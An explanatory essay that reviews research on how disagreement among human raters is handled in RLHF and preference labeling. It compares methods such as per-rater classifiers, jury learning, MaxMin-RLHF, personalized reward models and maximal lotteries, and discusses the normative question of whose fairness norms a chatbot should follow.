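Ouyang and colleagues told raters to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They described the result as aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they prioritized helpfulness in the training labels but asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same two responses could therefore be ranked differently in training and in the evaluation.

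Other early projects gave raters different roles. Coyne quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter the raters by agreement. In the same year, DeepMind asked raters whether responses broke specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements.

More recent public documents give more detail about how models should handle conflicts. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its standard for model behaviour, uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between the company's goals. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's.

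OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed, while developers or users can override the defaults. For unclear cases, the company provides lists of considerations to weigh and examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. It also explains how to handle some specific conflicts, such as when honesty conflicts with warmth, where the model should be polite but not tell a white lie.

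A ranking of instructions determines whose instructions take priority, but not necessarily what is fair. If a developer tells its chatbot to treat comments about different groups identically, the chain of command favours response A. If neither the developer nor the user has addressed this, a rater still has to decide which response better fits the defaults. OpenAI says that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

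OpenAI also says that the Model Spec does not cover its whole training process or every internal policy distinction. RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, a trade press article, reports that the Model Spec is meant to guide the people who rank responses. However, the published version does not show what current raters read, how many of them judge a contested comparison, or what OpenAI does when they disagree.

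This secrecy weakens one of the main arguments for prescriptive instructions. Röttger and colleagues argue that a written standard creates accountability because people can inspect it and object to it, which they can't do if the standard is secret. In 2021, the public learned of 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators because a whistleblower shared them.

### When written principles don't decide the answer

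Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles would settle a comparison between two responses. They used two public datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness labels and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o considered 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, and judged for each principle which response followed it better, or whether neither clearly did.

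For each pair of responses, the principles were in consensus if at least one favoured one response and none favoured the other. They conflicted if they favoured different responses, which happened in about 15–20% of pairs, and were indifferent if none favoured either.

Human labels also went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the general preferences of PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets them as raters misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that the principles people enforce can differ from the written ones.

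But the raters can't have misread the 21 principles, because the researchers chose those principles after the raters had finished. Anthropic had left its raters free to use their own interpretations. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on Anthropic's dataset. The human figures therefore combine carelessness, different norms, and differences between people's interpretations and GPT-4o's.

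The conflicts are more informative about raters' priorities. In Anthropic's dataset, raters most often prioritized rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often prioritized being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every conflict. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the raters' labels ranked the principles similarly, reversing the order of only 14% and 21% of pairs. If the instructions don't rank the principles, the raters' choices can create a ranking that the reward model then learns.

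Adding detail to the instructions does not necessarily solve the problem. Buyl and colleagues point out that narrower principles may conflict less often but leave more cases undecided. Adding principles covers more cases but is likely to create new conflicts.

The same choices arise when a language model replaces human raters. Buyl and colleagues quote an Anthropic description of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. The model drew one principle at a time, so when two principles conflicted, the verdict could depend on which one it happened to draw.

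### Do better instructions remove disagreement?

Better instructions can remove disagreement that comes from ambiguity. When raters understand a word like "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question before attributing their disagreement to values. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach genuine consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This suggests that some disputes come from vague language, although employees of one company may already share many assumptions.

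Higher agreement can also mean only that the people who wrote the instructions chose a norm. For example, one set of guidelines might require moderators to treat the comments about Muslims and Lutherans identically, while another might allow them to protect the more vulnerable group. Raters could reach a kappa of 0.78 under either set, even if their labels under one were the opposite of their labels under the other. Kappa would measure how consistently they applied the guidelines, but not whether they accepted the norm.

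Röttger and colleagues tested only one set of detailed guidelines, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by randomly giving raters opposing guidelines, then asking everyone which response they personally consider fairer. If the guidelines had only cleared up a misunderstanding about the facts, raters in both groups should tend to agree. If their opinions remained divided, the guidelines would have hidden a conflict without resolving it. If each group adopted the norm in its own guidelines, the instructions would have changed people's views.

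No guidelines cover every case, so raters fill the gaps with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that biases can persist when the instructions are explicit. They therefore recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work.

Raters could also record which part of the guidelines they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that they usually do not, so the connection between a rule and a label is lost. With this record, a developer could tell whether two raters disagreed because they interpreted the same clause differently or because they applied different clauses. The developer may need to clarify the wording in the first case and decide which clause takes priority in the second.

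A developer who needs consistent labels can still ask raters for their own opinions separately. In the invented example, 95 of 100 raters agree that the company's policy requires response B, but 60 think A is fairer. A developer who asked only about the policy would see a clear standard and reliable raters, and would not learn that most of those raters consider B less fair.

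## Which methods act on disagreement instead of averaging it, and what do they cost?

If 60 of 100 raters think response A is fairer and 40 think B is, the standard method tunes the chatbot to give A almost every time. Other methods keep the two groups' views separate for longer. A developer can predict each rater's answer separately, train for the group that is worst off, give different users different chatbots, or have the chatbot choose between answers at random. Most of these methods need more information about raters than the standard one. Each also uses its own rule to decide what the chatbot says, and those rules favour different norms.

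### Predicting each rater's label

One method postpones the majority vote until after training. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three raters from a pool of 18 had labelled each post as hate speech or not. The classifier has one shared network and a separate output layer for each of the 18 raters. Each label adjusts the shared network and the output layer of the rater who gave it. For a new post, the classifier predicts all 18 raters' labels and takes a majority vote.

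The table compares this design with a classifier trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged posts that most raters also called hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 |
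| 18 separate classifiers | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, 18 output layers | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The shared network had the best F1 and took only two minutes longer to train than the classifier that used majority labels. It raised fewer false alarms than that classifier but missed more hate speech. The separate classifiers did worst, probably because each learned from only one person's labels.

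The final vote still overrules the minority, but the developer can see the split first. When the 18 predictions for a post were divided, the real raters tended to disagree too, and the classifier made more mistakes. A company could send those posts to a human moderator, or replace the majority vote with another rule without retraining the classifier.

However, each rater has to label many posts. The Gab raters averaged about 4,800 labels each. On a second dataset, in which 82 raters marked emotions in Reddit posts, the method did slightly worse than majority labels for four of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did slightly better than majority labels for four of the six. A developer who filters raters this way loses the views of those who labelled fewer posts.

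*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a design that needs fewer resources. It groups raters who tend to agree and trains one model for each group. The paper reports better results than either majority labels or one model per rater on several subjective tasks. Grouping supplements the data from raters with few labels with data from similar raters, but it hides disagreement within each group.

### Choosing a jury

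Once a model can predict individual raters, a developer can decide which of them should have a vote. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system in which a practitioner specifies the seats on a jury, for example six men and six women. The system then judges a new comment in four steps:

1. Draw raters at random who fit the seats.
2. Predict how each of them would label the comment.
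3. Average the predictions, or take a majority vote if the question is yes or no.
4. Repeat with many other draws and return the verdict of the median jury.

The variation between draws shows how much the verdict depends on which individuals fill the seats. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. If jurors voted seven to five for response A, replacing two of A's supporters with supporters of B would be enough.

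The training data came from 17,280 people, who each rated at least 20 comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Twenty ratings give little information about one person, so the system also learns from raters who share that person's stated characteristics, such as gender or politics. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 points for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

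Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. They changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jurors matters, but this doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

Reserving jury seats by gender or race can miss differences in norms, because most disagreement occurs within demographic groups. But the system also lets practitioners pick individual jurors. They could fill six seats with raters whose past answers accepted unequal treatment and six with raters whose answers rejected it. How much say a minority gets therefore depends on who composes the jury, and Gordon and colleagues hold that practitioners should make such choices openly.

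### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who doesn't want to choose a jury can fix a rule in advance, such as helping whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove that a single reward model fails groups with distinctive preferences.

Suppose 80% of labels come from a group that chooses A 90% of the time, and 20% come from a group that chooses A 10% of the time. A then gets 74% of the pooled labels, which is 16 percentage points below the larger group's rate and 64 points above the smaller group's.

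The theorem turns this distance into a loss. It takes the policy tuned on everyone's labels and compares its value to one group with the value of a policy tuned for that group alone. The difference is at least:

c × ε × (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the labels, and ε measures how much more the group differs from others than those others differ among themselves. β is the tuning penalty, and c depends on technical properties of the reward model and the policy. The last step of the published proof seems to leave out two squares, so the argument supports only a smaller loss, c × ε² × (1 − η)² / β², which still grows as the group's share shrinks.

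Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for reward models trained on pooled labels. But any single policy will fall short of some group's ideal when groups want different things, and that includes the policy their own method produces. Their method changes who bears the loss by training for:

maximise: (lowest average of r_u(x, y) among the groups u) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Each group u has its own reward model r_u. Raters don't come with group labels, so the method has to find the groups as well:

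1. Start with a fixed number of reward models, such as two.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
5. Tune the policy, checking at each update which group has the lowest average score and moving towards that group's reward model.

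Step 5 compares scores from separately trained reward models, but preference labels don't determine the zero point of each model's scale. Developers therefore need a way to make the scales comparable, and their choice affects whom the method helps.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the labels favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced ones that were positive and short. The experiment did not test conflicting preferences, because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

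The larger experiment used Tulu 2 7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters with opposite tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's. In the pooled-label columns, the ratio is the relative size of the two groups.

| Groups | Pooled labels, 1:1 | Pooled labels, 10:1 | Worst-off training |
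|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for a child / for a PhD student | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Concise / informative | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

With a ratio of 10:1, pooling left the smaller group worse off than before tuning. Worst-off training helped both groups, but it seems to have used groups of equal size, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Its average advantage in that column is about three percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, and 50 independent comparisons would give each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points.

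The method correctly identified the two groups within four rounds, which is unsurprising because every simulated rater followed one of two opposite instructions. Real raters will rarely divide so neatly. *MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives make training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning against them takes a lot of compute.

### Separate reward models for separate preferences

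Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, call averaging unfair in itself because a group's influence depends on how many labels it supplies. They simulated 971 comparisons on 20 prompts by 60 raters in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They then sorted the data into three clusters and trained a simple reward model on each.

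A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while the separate models predicted 67.9%. The separate models also reduced the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate.

The experiment can't support that conclusion because each group had 20 raters, although the results table labels one group the majority and the other two minorities. The single reward model also did worse than chance, which makes it a weak baseline. If the test data contained about 80 comparisons per group, each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap could have narrowed by chance.

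The three groups differ in style, not norms, and a user who likes short answers loses nothing when someone else gets long ones. The researchers also scored each comparison with the reward model for the matching preference and never tuned a chatbot, so they didn't have to decide which of the three reward models one should follow when users disagree.

### A chatbot for each user

One way to avoid that decision is to follow a different reward model for each user. Training a full model for every person would require far too many labels, so researchers look for a few patterns that people's preferences share. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a family of such methods, including one that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. They calculate a person's score for a response as a weighted sum of a few shared scores:

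r_n(x, y) = w_n1 · v₁(x, y) + w_n2 · v₂(x, y) + … + w_nK · v_K(x, y)

The functions v₁ to v_K are the same for everyone, and the weights w_n belong to person n. The formula is called low-rank because K is small compared with the number of people. Suppose v₁ rewards identical treatment and v₂ rewards protection of vulnerable groups. Response A scores 1 on v₁ and 0 on v₂, and response B scores 0 on v₁ and 1 on v₂. A person with weights of 2 and 1 gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and would choose A 73% of the time. Someone with the opposite weights would choose B 73% of the time. In practice, the shared functions rarely have such clear meanings.

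The developer learns the shared scores once from a large dataset that records who gave each label. After that, the developer only has to estimate K weights for each new user, and Freedman cites a 2025 result that ten comparisons can be enough to do so.

This works well for recipes and writing style, where the answer mainly affects the user. Fairness disputes are usually about other people. If a moderator's chatbot advises deleting the comment about Muslims, the deletion affects its author and the people who might have read it. They may hold a different norm, and nobody asked for their preferences.

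Personalization could also make moderation less consistent. Suppose seven in ten moderators on a platform prefer identical treatment, and every moderator has a chatbot that agrees with them. Two moderators chosen at random would then get conflicting advice about the same comment 42% of the time. Both camps could object, since whether a comment stays up would depend on who was on duty. A forum could avoid the problem by choosing one norm for all its moderators, but its members would then have to settle their disagreement in some other way.

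Personalization can also reinforce what users already believe. Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit how far it should go for this reason.

Freedman instead uses personal reward models as a jury. The language model writes several candidate answers, the jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Because the aggregation happens after training, the developer can replace jurors as values change or inspect each juror's vote.

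To test this, Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by setting how much each population cared about six moral values, such as equality, loyalty and respect for authority. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the same was true for only one of the three questions.

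On gender equality, mixed juries usually picked the 16th-century juries' favourite answer when they counted only first choices or used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. They usually picked the 20th-century juries' favourite when they used the Borda count or the Copeland rule. The simulation shows how a voting rule can decide which norm prevails, but not how often this would happen with real people, because Freedman set the raters' values by hand.

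### Lotteries for majority cycles

Sometimes no option beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose a third of raters rank three moderation policies X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Whichever policy the developer picks, most raters would prefer the same alternative.

A maximal lottery deals with such cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. Define the margin M(y, z) as the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every response z:

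average of M(y, z) over responses y drawn from p ≥ 0

In the example, every margin is one-third in one direction or the other. Let the lottery choose X, Y and Z with probabilities a, b and c. The condition gives three inequalities:

- against X: (c − b)/3 ≥ 0, so c is at least b;
- against Y: (a − c)/3 ≥ 0, so a is at least c;
- against Z: (b − a)/3 ≥ 0, so b is at least a.

All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each policy gets one-third.

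If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. A response with 51% support then wins every time, so the rule does nothing for a minority that faces a consistent majority. But adding exact copies of a response can't change the result, as it can in a Borda count.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole policy. The developer trains a model that reads two responses and predicts the share of people who would prefer one to the other. The policy then maximises its worst result against any other policy:

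maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the chance that a response from π beats a response from π′. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against earlier versions of itself. With a single prompt and no penalty for diverging from the starting model, the solution is the maximal lottery.

In practice, developers add a penalty, and its size determines how strongly the model favors the majority's choice. If raters split 60–40 in favor of response A over B, and the starting model gives each half of the time, Nash learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 would give A 73% of the time, compared with 98% for RLHF with β at 0.1. Nash learning favors A less here because it uses win rates, where A's lead is small, while RLHF uses scores. With a weight of 0.01, Nash learning would give A almost every time.

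Choosing answers at random has a particular drawback in disputes over fairness. In the three-way cycle, a moderator who asked about the same case twice would get different advice two-thirds of the time. People who disagree about which policy is fair might all object to treating identical cases differently by chance.

### The same 100 raters under six rules

These methods can produce very different results, as the earlier example of a general moderation policy shows. Of 100 raters, 55 ranked identical treatment (A) first, then identical treatment with exceptions for disadvantage (C), then protection of the vulnerable group by default (B). The other 45 ranked them C, B, A. Suppose each rater values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 0.5 and a last choice at 0.

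| Rule | Answer | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, all labels kept | C | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst-off group, one fixed answer | C | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Worst-off group, random answers allowed | A one-third of the time, C two-thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Favourite of a randomly chosen rater | A 55% of the time, C 45% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
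| Personal chatbots | A for the 55, C for the 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The worst-off rule rejects A and B because each is somebody's last choice. If randomizing is allowed, the rule raises A's probability until both groups do equally well. If A has probability p, the 55 get p + 0.5(1 − p) and the 45 get 1 − p, which are equal when p is one-third.

The standard reward model also picks C, so giving up averaging doesn't necessarily change the answer. In this case, the maximal lottery gives 45 people their last choice every time, so a developer who adopted Nash learning to protect minorities would fail to protect them.

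Personal chatbots look perfect in the table only because it counts an answer's value to the person who receives it. The table leaves out people whose comments are deleted.

A jury could produce almost any of these results. If twelve jurors each voted for their first choice, A would win with seven jurors from the larger camp, and C would win with seven from the smaller camp.

None of the rules is neutral between norms. The maximal lottery gives priority to majorities, the worst-off rule to equal outcomes between groups, and personal chatbots to individual choice. A developer therefore has to decide how to treat people who disagree, which is itself a normative question, before the method can resolve their disagreement.

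### What developers have to know about raters

Halpern and colleagues explain why egalitarian rules need more than one comparison from each person. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's values prefers the first response (2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1). With only one comparison per rater, the developer can't tell how divided people are, and so can't tell which response such a rule should favour.

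The table compares what the methods need. The figures come from the studies above and are not strict minimums.

| Method | Must link labels to raters? | Labels per rater | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer for each rater | Yes | About 4,800 on Gab | Loses raters who label little |
| Chosen jury | Yes | At least 20 | Raters' personal characteristics |
| Worst-off training | Yes | Enough to find each rater's group | Several reward models, unstable training |
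| Personal chatbots | Yes | About 10, once the shared scores exist | Inconsistent treatment of third parties |
| Nash learning | No | One | A model that compares pairs, and self-play |

Developers who link labels to raters also build up a record of what each rater believes about race, religion and gender. They can replace names with numbers, but the record of opinions remains, and in jury learning it also includes each rater's politics and ethnicity.

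There is also little evidence yet that these methods lead to fairer treatment. In the studies described here, real people supplied labels only for classifiers of hate speech, toxicity and emotion. Chakraborty, Gopinadh and Freedman simulated their raters, and Halpern and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries mathematically. None of these researchers trained a chatbot on labels from people with conflicting fairness norms and then asked the outvoted raters whether they preferred the result.

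### When a small group can block everyone else

Group size doesn't affect the result of the worst-off rule. In the example with 100 raters, the result would be the same if one camp had 99 members and the other had one. This protects a small minority from being outvoted, but it also gives a lot of power to a group that refuses to compromise.

Suppose one more rater joins, who values B at 1 and both other answers at 0. If the method treats this person as a separate group, any policy that never gives B is now worth nothing to the worst-off group. The best policy under the rule becomes:

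- A 33% of the time;
- B 44% of the time;
- C 22% of the time.

Every group then gets a value of 0.44, down from 0.67 for the original two groups. Less than 1% of the raters have turned an answer that nobody else ranks first into the most common one.

The method might not give this rater a separate group, because the developer fixes the number of groups in advance. With only two reward models, it would assign the rater to one of the existing groups, and the answer would hardly change. The number of groups therefore determines who can block an answer. Adding groups keeps small minorities from being averaged away, but with too many, individuals can veto popular answers. A developer could set a minimum group size, but would have to justify excluding people in smaller groups.

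### Reasons to answer strategically

Like the Borda count, most of these rules give some raters a reason to misrepresent their views. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by voting insincerely under any rule that always picks one winner, has at least three possible winners, and doesn't let a single voter decide every outcome.

Under the worst-off rule, raters can gain by appearing less satisfied than they are. Suppose the 55 raters who favour A claim that C is worthless to them, when they value it at 0.5. The method then selects A half the time instead of a third of the time. Their true value rises from 0.67 to 0.75, while the value to the honest 45 falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

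Maximal lotteries resist manipulation when a majority agrees on its first choice. In the same example, the 45 already rank A last and can do nothing to stop it from winning. But in a cycle, raters can gain by ranking another policy above their favourite. Suppose the raters who rank the policies X, Y, Z value them at 1, 0.8 and 0. The equal lottery gives them 0.6 on average. If they pretend to prefer Y to X, Y beats both alternatives and wins outright, which gives them 0.8.

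Raters could lie about who they are to gain influence over a jury. Moderators in the study by Gordon and colleagues gave non-binary people a share of jury seats 31.5 times their share of the dataset, so each non-binary rater's influence rose by about that factor on average. The dataset relied on raters' own descriptions of themselves, so an organised group could falsely claim a characteristic that practitioners tend to favour.

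If the system follows the favourite of a randomly chosen rater, raters have no incentive to exaggerate. A rater's answer matters only if that rater is chosen, and then an honest answer gets them what they want. But the system would also follow careless or malicious raters, and it would never choose a compromise that everyone ranks second. Users of personal chatbots also have a reason to answer honestly, as long as their answers affect only their own chatbot. If the developer puts the same personal reward models on a jury, users again have a reason to exaggerate.

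## When may one norm stand for everyone, and who decides?

Suppose again that seven of ten raters prefer response A, which advises a moderator to treat the comments about Muslims and Lutherans the same way. The other three prefer response B, which lets the moderator delete only the comment about Muslims. Whether the company may give every user response A depends partly on why it asked the raters. The three dissenters have probably made a mistake if their job was to apply the company's policy. But if the company wanted the raters to represent the public, it needs a reason to apply seven people's norm to everyone.

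### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* by Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and the same three votes mean something different under each. Raters can stand in for the company, which Coyne calls extension, or they can supply evidence about a fact or a community's opinion. In the third role, they exercise authority as representatives of the public, whether or not they are likely to be correct.

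| Raters' role | What the three votes for B mean | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the company | A misreading of the policy, or a gap in it | Correct the labels or clarify the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Some reason to doubt that A is correct | Weigh the votes by the raters' reliability |
| Evidence about public opinion | Perhaps 30% of the public prefers B | Record the split |
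| Authority | Three representatives opposed A | Use a decision rule that the losers have reason to accept |

How strongly a vote supports a factual claim depends on how accurate the raters are. Suppose one of two responses, A or B, is in fact fairer, each is equally likely to be the fairer one before the vote, and the raters judge independently. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a seven-to-three vote for A gives it an 84% chance of being fairer. If a shared blind spot makes each rater right only 40% of the time, the same vote gives A a 16% chance, and a larger panel would usually make the wrong answer look more certain.

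Coyne assigns roles mainly by the kind of standard a question depends on. Raters should supply evidence on questions of fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, and evidence about opinion on questions that depend on what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, either the company or representatives of the public should decide. Coyne leaves the chatbot's tone mostly to the company, which has an interest in how its product sounds, and gives political controversies to representatives.

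Fairness, which isn't among his examples, could belong in any of these categories. People who believe fairness has a correct answer will want evidence, while people who think it depends on a community's standards will want something like a poll. A company therefore has to take a position on what fairness is before deciding how to count the labels.

Extension leaves the company clearly responsible for what its chatbot does, but it lets a few employees make contested decisions. Authority is more democratic but harder to establish. Coyne argues that raters can have it only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the company agrees to be bound by their answers. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT would not qualify, because the company selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Coyne also warns that a company could shift blame for bad results onto raters by claiming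 to follow their independent judgment while still controlling their answers.

Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. For example, a company could choose the tone itself and ask a representative panel about fairness. This needs more computing power, and someone still has to decide how to combine the dimensions. Suppose 70% of raters think response A is fairer and 80% think response B is clearer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A leads by 0.85 on fairness and B by 1.39 on clarity, so A wins overall only if fairness gets more than 62% of the weight. Coyne acknowledges this problem but notes that an ordinary reward model also weighs the dimensions, only implicitly. He thinks developers should ask who has the standing to set the weights, as they should for any other contested judgement.

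### Aggregation as collective choice

If raters have authority, combining their labels is a kind of election. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should treat it as one and choose the voting rule deliberately. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people accept, and better answers to factual questions because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important. The predictions are reasonable but untested in the paper.

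The theory of voting can't supply a rule that everyone must accept. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. He required a rule to meet three conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

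Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all three conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Researchers usually relax the last condition, as in the Borda count, but this leaves many rules to choose from. A developer can learn from the theory which properties each rule lacks, but still has to defend choosing one rule over the others.

The developer also has to decide who gets a vote. Conitzer and colleagues begin with everyone the system affects, a much wider group than its raters. For the moderator's chatbot, this includes people who write and read comments on the forum and may never use the chatbot. If asking them all is impractical, a developer could draw a representative panel, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint someone to rate on their behalf.

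Even a well-run vote may not give the losing side a good reason to accept the result. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, treat alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They argue that following a user's intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", is an incomplete goal for a system that deals with many parties, and that meeting it does not justify the system's conduct to the people affected. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process and that a company can publicly justify to people with different values.

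This changes what the company owes the three dissenters. Being helpful to the moderator is not enough to decide the case, because the people who wrote the comments have a claim to impartial treatment and Muslim readers have a claim to take part without intimidation. The company may have to reject one claim, but it should be able to give a reason that doesn't assume its own moral outlook is correct. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) likewise argues that the central task is to find fair principles people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than identify the true ones.

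People also disagree about which processes are fair. Some would give every member of the forum an equal vote, while others would give a threatened minority a veto. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that current methods (crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles) provide neither good enough grounds for believing a morally controversial answer nor the political legitimacy to impose it.

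### When dissenters know something

Another reason to keep dissent is that the majority may be wrong. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement matters for more than subjective questions. Researchers often assume otherwise, as Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who sees that someone could combine a chatbot's answer with other data to expose private information. If no other evaluator notices, a majority vote discards the most useful judgement.

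Some researchers use the term perspectival homogenization for any part of an AI system's development that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Majority votes can suppress disagreement by excluding a view, and averages can do so by diluting it. The choice of raters can also have this effect, as can publishing a dataset with only combined labels. They want developers to check for the problem at each stage, because the team that collects the labels often can't see how the finished model behaves.

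The word "relevant" limits the claim, since Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think every minority view should be kept. Part of their test comes from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy which holds that people who have faced and resisted a form of oppression can become better at recognising it. Suppose the three raters who chose B have this experience and are right about such comments 80% of the time, while the other seven are right 55% of the time. On the same assumptions as before, there is now a 94% chance that B is the fairer response, even though A won the vote seven to three.

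The calculation depends on knowing which raters are reliable, and questions of fairness have no established correct answers to check them against. A rater's demographic group is a poor guide to reliability. According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, a standpoint comes from critical reflection with others on a group's situation, so not every member has it and some outsiders do. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organisations, although a company that picks the organisations can influence what it will hear.

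They also recommend letting raters explain their answers and respond to one another instead of always working alone. Poorly reasoned judgements could then be given less weight, and one rater's good argument could change the others' minds.

Fazelpour and Fleisher's case for dissent is strongest when dissenters have noticed something others missed. If all ten raters know the same facts, have heard the same arguments and still rank equality and protection differently, there may be little left to learn from the minority. The split could still give the company reason to be less confident, but not necessarily to adopt the minority's answer. They deliberately focus on knowledge and leave the political case for dissent to others.

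### Prejudice, rights and the need to act

Some dissent deserves no influence over a system's behaviour. In the study by Sap and colleagues, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find prejudiced posts less racist. Preserving those ratings could make a moderation system more tolerant of abuse. Representative sampling would not solve this, because prejudice can be common in the population.

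A related objection is that basic rights should not depend on how many people support them. If most raters approved of a chatbot that helped landlords reject Muslim tenants, the tenants would still have just as strong a claim to equal treatment. In a 2022 essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that some uses of AI must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. On this view, votes can settle a question only when rights don't already determine the answer.

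Preserving disagreement also raises a practical problem, because a system often has to choose a single action. A moderation system either deletes a comment or leaves it up. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could sometimes have separate systems, but they note that a national government may need a single system for everyone.

These are good reasons not to give every view a share of the outcome, but weaker reasons to delete dissenting labels, because a developer can enforce one rule and still record who opposed it and why.

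It is also hard to tell which labels express prejudice. A rater might choose response A because they believe in equal treatment, or because they want a hostile question about Muslims to stay on the forum. Since A is the majority answer, a filter that removed only minority answers would miss the prejudiced rater and might remove someone who chose B to protect Muslims. The company would need to know the raters' reasons, but prejudiced raters may not give theirs honestly.

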